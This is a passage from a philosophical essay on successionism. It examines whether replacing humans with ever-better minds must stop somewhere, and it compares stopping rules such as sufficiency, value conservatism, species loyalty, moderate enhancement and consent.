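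Improvement could stop well before it reached a physical limit. Designers could get stuck on a local peak, where every small change to a mind makes it worse. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely near the human level, because designers can change a mind in so many directions and can also jump to a very different design. But the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a case against the singularity hypothesis argues that researchers may get diminishing returns even as they improve, because the discoveries that remain are harder. It adds that progress also depends on many components, such as computation and storage, and any one of them could hold up the rest.

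Chalmers answers the worry about diminishing returns by arguing that small differences in ability can have large effects. The gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small compared with the range of possible minds, but Turing helped bring about the computer. Neither side has much evidence about minds far above our own, so the practical ceiling could be almost anywhere between our level and the physical ceiling.

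All this is mostly about intelligence, and a more intelligent mind may not have a better life. Chalmers notes that as minds get better at designing minds, their capacity for science is more likely to grow than their capacity for happiness. He adds that they might still get better at making other minds happy. Even so, the best possible life might need only moderate intelligence, and minds could then keep getting more intelligent long after their lives had stopped improving.

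When people ask whether value has a limit, they often mean the value of whole futures rather than kinds of mind. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), an essay published by Forethought, separates our chance of avoiding a future with almost no value from how good the future will be if we do avoid it. If nearly all the remaining futures were almost as good as the best possible one, we would have little reason to work on improving them.

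*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay *No easy eutopia*, explains why it matters whether value has a limit. On an unbounded view, the value of a future has no maximum. Total utilitarianism is an example, because it holds that more happy people always make a world better. If value also rises in proportion to the resources we use, a future close to the best one must use nearly everything within reach. A bounded view sets a maximum, but even that may be very hard to reach. According to *No easy eutopia*, most plausible views are "fussy", which means that only a narrow range of the futures we could bring about would achieve most of the value available.

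The value of a kind of mind could have a ceiling even if the value of a future has none. If the best possible mind had a life worth 1,000, a future could still get better by containing more of those minds. That might be a reason to make more of them, but not to replace them with something else. Conversely, a future might have a maximum value even if minds could keep getting better. So successionists who appeal to better *kinds* of mind can't rely on the claim that the total value of a future has no limit.

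### Choosing when there is no best option

If minds could improve without end, it is hard to say when anyone should stop making better ones. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle by the philosopher John Pollock that raises the same difficulty. Most good wine improves for some years and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Pollock asks when we should drink it.

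Suppose you will live forever, don't mind waiting, and have a bottle of wine that gets better every day. Whichever day you choose to drink it, it would have been better the day after. But if you keep waiting for that reason, you will never taste it, which is the worst outcome.

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, discusses a standard decision rule he calls the "optimality prescription", which is to choose an action whose expected value no alternative beats. Pollock objects to the rule because people can fail to do what they decide to do, but EverBetter Wine raises a different problem. Drinking the wine on any given day is worse than drinking it on some other day, and never drinking it is worst of all, so no option satisfies the rule.

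Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, argues that we shouldn't treat decision-making as a search for the best plan, since there is no suitable way to define one. He proposes a process that never finishes and has no precise target. This seems a sensible way to run a career, where you can take a decent job and move if a better one comes up. It works less well for replacing humanity, because once the last humans have died, nobody can go back to a plan that includes them.

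Philosophers of religion have argued about a larger version of the same puzzle. Leibniz thought that a perfect God would create the best of all possible worlds. But perhaps there is no best world, because God could always improve on any world, for instance by adding another happy creature. The philosopher William Rowe argued that in that case no creator could be perfect, because whatever world it made, it could have made a better one, and would have been a better creator if it had.

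Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder replied in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (1994) by imagining a creator who sorts the possible worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then uses a random device to pick an acceptable one. The creator could have made a better world, but this would have been true whichever world it made, so it isn't a fault in the choice. Rowe answered that a creator with a higher standard for what is acceptable would seem to be better, and there may be no highest standard either.

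Rowe's answer shows that our choice of where to stop can be open to criticism. If you open the EverBetter Wine after one afternoon, when you could easily have waited a year, you have chosen poorly. But if there is no best option, choosing less than the best can't in itself be a fault, and an agent may pick an option that is good enough.

Likewise, a kind of mind that stops making better successors isn't irrational just because a better kind is possible. This applies to humans as much as to posthumans, provided that human life is good enough. Whether it is good enough is a moral question outside decision theory.

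Unlimited value also causes trouble when there is a risk of failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major challenges to the view that we should always maximise expected value. Suppose that each new kind of mind is twice as valuable as the last, but each attempt to make one has a 10% chance of destroying everything. An attempt multiplies the expected value by 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, so someone who maximises expected value will always try again. Twenty attempts multiply the expected value by about 127,000 but leave only a 12% chance that anyone is still alive.

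The same person would stop if value had a limit. If the successive kinds were worth 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, never reaching 2, the first two attempts would be worth the risk. The third would offer a 90% chance of 1.875, and its expected value of about 1.69 is less than the 1.75 already achieved.

### Ten periods of climbing

Time is limited too, even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a civilisation has ten periods and begins at stage 0. Each step up to a better kind of mind takes one period, and nobody gets anything of value during that period. Once the civilisation stops improving, it spends the remaining periods at the stage it has reached.

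The next table compares two ways value could rise. In the first, a period at stage n is worth 2 − 1/2ⁿ, so the value approaches 2 but never reaches it. In the second, a period at stage n is worth 2ⁿ, so the value doubles with every stage.

| Steps before stopping | Periods left to live | Total with a limit | Total with doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 13.5 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 32 |
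| 3 | 7 | 13.125 | 56 |
| 8 | 2 | about 4 | 512 |
| 9 | 1 | about 2 | 512 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit on value, the civilisation does best if it stops after two steps, even though better minds are still possible. A third step would raise the value of each of the last seven periods from 1.75 to 1.875, a total gain of 0.875, but taking that step would use up a period worth 1.75.

If value doubles with each period of climbing, the civilisation should spend eight or nine of its ten periods climbing. With 100 periods, it should climb for 98 or 99, and all the value would come in the last one or two. If it never stops climbing, it gets nothing, like someone who never opens a wine that keeps improving.

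These results depend on the assumption that climbing civilisations don't enjoy the stages on the way. If they instead lived at each stage for one period and spent the next climbing, five steps would use up all the available time.

| Steps before stopping | Total with a limit | Total with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 13 | 17 |
| 2 | 13 | 27 |
| 3 | 11.75 | 39 |
| 4 | 10 | 47 |
| 5 | about 8 | 31 |

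A civilisation that always climbs no longer ends up with nothing, because it spends some time living at each stage. But it still does worse than one that stops at the right moment. If value doubles with each step, the best choice is to stop after four steps, and if value has a limit, it is to stop after one or two.

If people could live fully at one stage while building the next, they would give up nothing by climbing. A civilisation that never stopped would then get a total of about 18 if value has a limit and 1,023 if it doubles at each stage, and it couldn't do better by stopping early. So the possibility of a better mind doesn't by itself settle when to stop. The answer also depends on how much better the mind is, how long it takes to make and what everyone does in the meantime.

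The totals would also be the same whether humans gradually turned into the later kinds of mind or each kind died out to make room for the next. Chalmers thinks that replacing all humans with other systems would plausibly be bad for us and those we care about, but he sees a case that it would be good from a neutral standpoint, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity.

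In the second table, humans get 10 if they stay at stage 0. If the same people live through all five stages of the best climb, they get 47. But if each stage replaces the one before, the humans get 1, and the other 46 goes to beings who would otherwise never have existed.

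## Proposed stopping points

Totals like these depend on invented values, and nobody can measure the real ones. So a successionist who wants the replacements to stop at some point needs a principle for choosing that point. Philosophers have defended several principles that might work, though most of them were writing about enhancement, equality or works of art.

A good stopping rule should pass four tests:

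- There is a reason for it besides the wish to stop.
- It tells us where the sequence halts.
- It treats humans and successors alike.
- It would not have condemned the emergence of humans.

An example from *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) helps with the last of these. A tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of ours, debates whether to raise its intelligence to the level of modern humans. The tribe could hardly have foreseen modern medicine, let alone poetry and jokes. If a rule would have obliged them to refuse, it may be a bad rule for us too.

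The test is whether willing apes could have made way for humans without doing wrong, not whether they had a duty to. It is the easiest of the four to reject. A man who drives home drunk has done something wrong even if he arrives safely, and perhaps the apes would have been just as reckless, however well things turned out for us.

### Enough standing and enough well-being

If Buchanan is right that all persons have the same moral standing, however clever they are, then nobody may sacrifice a person for the sake of a better one, just as a surgeon may not kill a slow student to save a brilliant one. This rule applies to posthumans as it does to us, and it starts with the first kind of mind whose members are persons.

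On Earth, that may not have been our kind. Neanderthals made tools, cared for injured companions and had children with our ancestors. They died out about 40,000 years ago, perhaps partly because our ancestors took over their land. If Neanderthals were persons, the rule condemns any killing of them by our ancestors, but not the emergence of our species, which happened well over 100,000 years before they died out.

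The rule is weak because it protects only individuals, and people who are never conceived aren't individuals. It forbids Bostrom's exchange of six billion people but allows Shiller's childless last generation. Posthumans could disappear the same way, so the rule prevents violent replacement but doesn't end the sequence of replacements.

Another rule concerns how well lives go. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally about money is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. If we extend this idea to whole lives, then once a kind of mind can live well enough, the possibility of a better kind would give no reason to replace it.

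This rule fits a lot of ordinary moral thinking. A village with good food, schools and friendships doesn't have to disband because its land could support a happier village. The rule also leaves apes free to improve themselves, because it removes a reason for replacement but forbids nothing.

But this stopping point depends on how much is enough. If a life only has to be worth living, most humans already qualify and the sequence never starts. A successionist could set the bar higher, perhaps at a life without ageing or loneliness, so that only successors reach it, but would need a reason for putting it exactly there. Even then, when people fall short of a decent life, we usually have a reason to help them. Hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty, and hardly anyone thinks that richer people should replace them.

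The bar for "enough" must also be fixed if it is to halt the sequence. Governments usually measure poverty against either an absolute line, which stands for a fixed standard of living, or a relative line, which is a share of the typical income and rises as a country gets richer. If "enough" meant whatever the best available minds considered decent, it would rise like a relative poverty line, and every kind of mind would eventually fall below it.

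A drawback of a fixed bar is that even an enormous improvement above it gives no reason for replacement. Anyone who finds that too strict could count gains above the bar at a tenth of their normal weight. Suppose the bar is at 100, humans live exactly at the bar, and two later kinds of mind have lives worth 1,000 and 10,000. The first would count as 100 + 90 = 190 and the second as 100 + 990 = 1,090. This softer rule greatly weakens the case for replacing humans, but it only slows the sequence, because the improvements will eventually outweigh the harm of replacement if they keep getting larger.

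### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen, an Oxford political philosopher best known as a Marxist, argues in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) for a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. A museum that melted down a fine bronze statue to cast a slightly better one would be treating the old statue as a mere container for value.

Bader's review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes Cohen's essay, identifies three grounds for this bias. A thing can matter as the particular thing it is. It can also matter to certain people because of their relationship with it. And we should accept some things as they are rather than try to reshape them.

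Unlike a rule about moral standing, Cohen's principle covers replacement without killing. A valuable language or musical tradition ends with the last people who practise it, even if they all die contented in old age. The principle also allows coexistence, because making new minds needn't destroy anything.

The obvious objection is that people are irrationally attached to whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to reliable power, 60.2% preferred the combination they had, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group was getting. In the second group, 58.3% preferred their own service and only 5.8% wanted the reliable one. It's hard to believe that both groups happened to have what suited them.

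Bostrom and Ord's "reversal test" is meant to detect status quo bias. If somebody thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, we ask her whether it would be good to lower it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that we are at a peak, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few of the possible levels can be peaks, so she needs to explain why we are at one. She may have a good reason to oppose change, just as the United States could reasonably keep its old units of measurement because switching to metric would be expensive, even if metric is better.

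The test is a problem for people who think it would be bad for humans to gain any new mental kinds. Most of them would also think it bad to lose colour vision or music, and it would be a strange coincidence if we had exactly the right set. The test is much less of a problem for people who just don't want to be replaced. A woman who wouldn't exchange her husband for a better man, or for a worse one, isn't claiming that he is the best possible husband. Bostrom and Ord also admit that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, and replacing humanity would be about as large a change as possible.

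In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) defends an attitude like the wife's. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Nebel says Job still had reason to prefer that his first family had lived. He thinks valuing a thing can be like loving a person, in that a better substitute doesn't make up for losing it.

Nebel doesn't think that something deserves protection just because it exists. He imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, with no accidents, expense or confusion. The fact that people now drive on the left doesn't seem to be a reason to refuse. So Cohen's principle protects only what is valuable, and human life clearly is.

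It is harder to say where the principle would halt the sequence. Nebel says that the reason to preserve things isn't absolute, and that in the case of human intelligence the reasons for improvement may outweigh it. Suppose a replacement must be more than twice as good as what it replaces. If successive kinds of mind are worth 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on, the second isn't good enough to replace the first, but the third is. The rule then leads to fewer and larger replacements. But if no mind can be worth more than 2, no other kind is ever good enough to replace one worth 1. Without a limit on value, Cohen's principle only slows the sequence, unless we make it absolute and never replace a valuable kind of mind.

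Cohen's principle may also be less necessary than he thought. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that someone who only wants the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. Humans would then have a kind of value that no newly built mind could have, because our species has a history of some 300,000 years. Successors would begin with almost no history, so they might be easier to replace than we are. But history would be only one part of the total value, so enough posthuman happiness could outweigh it.

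Cohen's principle would have given the Australopithecus tribe a reason to hesitate, since something valuable would be lost when their way of life ended. But other reasons can outweigh this one, so it doesn't by itself make going ahead wrong.

### Taking the human side

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined kind, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens coming to Earth. After studying our history, they conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never get better until we are gone. Williams thought the only question left to ask humans who agreed with the aliens would be "Which side are you on?"

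On this view, we may favour humans because we are human. Our loyalty doesn't depend on our being the best minds in the universe, so we don't have to give it up if the aliens turn out to be better. In 2026, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the journalist Sigal Samuel restated the case for this kind of partiality in response to hopes for AI successors.

Critics call it speciesism, a charge that Peter Singer made famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). They say that speciesists, like racists, give extra weight to their own group's interests merely because it is their own group. Williams saw a difference, because "She's a human being" doesn't seem to need backing from claims about intelligence or character. Racists usually feel they have to back up their preference with such claims, and the claims are false.

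This is true of how people talk, but it doesn't show that they are right. Some racists have offered no further reason either, and their racism was no better for it. A stronger defence is that racism has victims, whereas the wish for humanity to carry on has none as long as no successors exist. This defence would fail once conscious successors existed, because favouring humans could then mean neglecting or hurting them. Loyalty to humans is therefore a better reason not to create our replacements than to mistreat them once they are here.

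A successionist might answer that we should take a cosmic point of view. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) discusses a book in which Ted Chu claims that humanity's purpose is to create "cosmic beings" with a will to keep evolving. Chu thinks that human happiness matters only as far as it serves this purpose. Blackford asks why anyone who doesn't already share the goal should adopt it, and he finds no convincing answer in Chu's book. Chu's beings wouldn't be a stopping point anyway, since he wants them to go on changing forever.

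Where loyalty halts the sequence depends on who may be loyal to whom. If the rule is that *humans* come first, it protects us but not our successors. If every kind of mind may take its own side, the first successors may refuse to make way for the second, just as we may refuse to make way for them. But when two kinds are both entitled to fight for their place, the rule doesn't determine which should win, so in practice the sequence halts with the first kind strong enough to keep its place.

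This wider rule passes the test about our ancestors because it permits loyalty without demanding it, so apes who wanted cleverer grandchildren would have done nothing wrong. For the same reason, it won't persuade people who have already shifted their loyalties. Someone who loves AIs more than humans can answer Williams's question by saying that she is on the AIs' side.

### Staying close to human life

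Some writers would allow humans to change up to a limit. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar supports moderate enhancement, which raises our abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans. He rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond those levels. He might therefore accept a treatment that let someone run as fast as an Olympic sprinter, but not one that let them run as fast as a cheetah.

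Agar's reason is that values can depend on species. An experience worth a great deal to humans might be worth nothing to posthumans, and he thinks we should judge by our own standards. He worries, for example, that people with radically extended lives might lose their attachment to those they now love. They might be glad of the change afterwards, but only because their values had changed too.

Blackford agrees that we have to start from our own values, but doubts that they support Agar's limit. People differ a lot in what they care about, and many of them resent the limits of human life, especially ageing. Human values also needn't include staying human. Blackford adds that people often make choices that will change their values, such as becoming a parent or joining the army, and we don't think they should avoid all such choices.

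He does see a special reason for caution, because the first radically enhanced people would have nobody's example to learn from. He therefore wants us to approach radical enhancement through a series of moderate ones, pausing along the way to assess the results. This limits only the pace of enhancement, and he hopes that humanity will eventually go far beyond the point where Agar would stop.

Agar's rule could unintentionally limit only the pace of enhancement, not its total extent. If "currently possible" means possible at the time, every moderate enhancement moves the limit. Suppose each generation raises some ability by 10%. After 25 generations, the ability will be more than ten times what it was, although no generation made a radical change. To prevent this, we would always have to measure enhancements against today's humans, and it isn't obvious why later generations should accept that.

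Even a fixed limit on enhancement would not cover an artificial mind built from scratch, because the limit applies only to changes in people. Agar argues separately against creating post-persons, but that argument concerns their moral standing, and successors might have wonderful lives without having higher moral standing than we do.

A fixed limit also does badly on the test about our ancestors. Australopithecus had a brain about a third the size of ours, so a jump to human intelligence would have been radical. The change took more than 100,000 generations, so a rule that allowed slow changes would have permitted it, but the same rule would also permit slow changes that led to posthumans.

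Erik Hoel (2022), in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, sets the limit at what we could still recognise. He admits that what counts as human is "awfully subjective", so he proposes a "Shakespeare Test". The test is whether Shakespeare's plays would still reflect something of life in a future civilisation, and whether its members could still appreciate them. Humans who lived on other planets and never fell ill could pass. Hoel thinks unconscious AIs would fail, as would a group mind that had absorbed billions of people.

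One of his reasons is that humanness is valuable in itself. He describes the plaster casts of the dead at Pompeii, some holding hands or sheltering children, and says we feel a thread between them and us that nobody should cut. His other reason is that our ethics doesn't apply to beings too different from us. Murder, for instance, might mean nothing to a digital mind that could make endless copies of itself.

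The second reason undermines some of Hoel's conclusions. If we can't make moral judgements about inhuman futures, we can't judge that they are horrible, as he does. We can only say that we have no grounds for choosing them. His first reason doesn't have this problem, but people disagree about how good humanness is. One commenter on the essay called it "the first thing we need to get rid of", arguing that human short-sightedness is wrecking the planet. Hoel could accept part of this, since people who planned further ahead might still enjoy *King Lear*.

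A conscious successor with all our mental states and an unimaginable new joy could laugh at Falstaff, quarrel with its children and pass the Shakespeare Test, even if there were no humans left. Hoel would object to losing us, but his test wouldn't detect the loss. The test limits what successors may be like, but it allows any number of replacements as long as each kind still understands Shakespeare.

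The Australopithecus tribe could also have demanded a future it recognised, and that demand would have ruled out humans. Hoel could reply that the tribe's way of life was worth less than ours. But then he would be ranking kinds of mind by value, and a successionist could ask why the ranking should stop at humans.

### The consent of those giving way

The remaining rule is that nobody has to give way to successors without agreeing to it. There is a good reason for this rule, since we already think people should have the main say over their own lives and over whether they have children. It applies to both humans and posthumans. The sequence stops at the first kind of mind that refuses to give way, so the stopping point isn't fixed in advance.

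The rule also lets the Australopithecus tribe go ahead, provided its members agree. Our actual ancestors couldn't have agreed to anything of the sort, but nobody decided to replace them, so nobody was obliged to ask for their consent.

A species can't give consent as one person can. If 60% of people voted for humanity to die out, this wouldn't entitle them to sterilise the other 40%. Each person can only agree not to have children, and since a small minority could repopulate the planet, humanity would probably continue. Most of us would welcome this, but for someone who thinks far better minds should have the Earth, it means that a few unwilling communities could delay the replacement.

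It may also be hard to give proper consent when the benefits are unimaginable. Vaccari would say that nobody can endorse what they can't understand. People who gave way to posthuman successors would understand quite well what they were giving up, but they couldn't grasp how good the successors' lives would be, which is supposed to be the reason for the sacrifice. Their consent might be valid, but it would be unwise for them to rely on enthusiastic descriptions of those lives.

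The greatest danger is that the successors might be the ones who persuade us to accept them. Minds far better than ours could probably convince us of almost anything, true or false. A small child will happily swap a banknote for a shiny coin, and we don't think this makes the swap fair. Consent would count for more if people gave it before the successors existed and could withdraw it later.

### Stopping at the first successor

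A successionist who doesn't want the first successors to be replaced in turn needs a rule that protects them but doesn't protect us. Cohen's principle, a fixed standard of a good enough life, and the right of each kind to take its own side would all protect successors once they existed. But these rules protect whoever exists, which currently means humans. It would be opportunistic to ignore them while replacing humans and invoke them only once the successors had arrived.

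Agar's limit and the rule that humans come first protect only humans, so the successors couldn't appeal to them. Hoel's test protects a way of life that some successors might share, but it protects them no more than it protects us. A rule that merely slows the sequence, such as Blackford's series of small steps, would slow the replacement of humans as much as that of successors.

None of these proposals provides a line that matters in itself and that successors cross but humans don't. The successionist could still meet the demand for parity by finding one.

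Consent is the only rule that could produce the result he wants. If humans freely agreed to give way and the first successors later refused to do the same, the sequence would stop with those successors. The rule would have treated everyone alike, since humans could also have refused. But the successors would keep their place because they had refused, and they would be just as entitled to it if their minds were no better than ours.

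| Rule | Where the sequence halts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal standing above a threshold | Nowhere, though no kind may kill persons to make room for better ones | A kind can still die out by having no children |
| A good enough life | At the first kind above a fixed bar | Even huge gains above the bar don't count |
| Keeping existing value | Where no possible gain outweighs the loss | We sometimes keep the lesser of two goods |
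| Loyalty to one's own kind | At the first kind able to hold its place | Two kinds may both be entitled to fight |
| Moderate enhancement only | Near today's human abilities | People who want to go further may not |
| A recognisable future | Before minds that Shakespeare would mean nothing to | Human-like successors could still replace us |
| Consent | At the first kind whose members refuse | A small minority can block what most people want |
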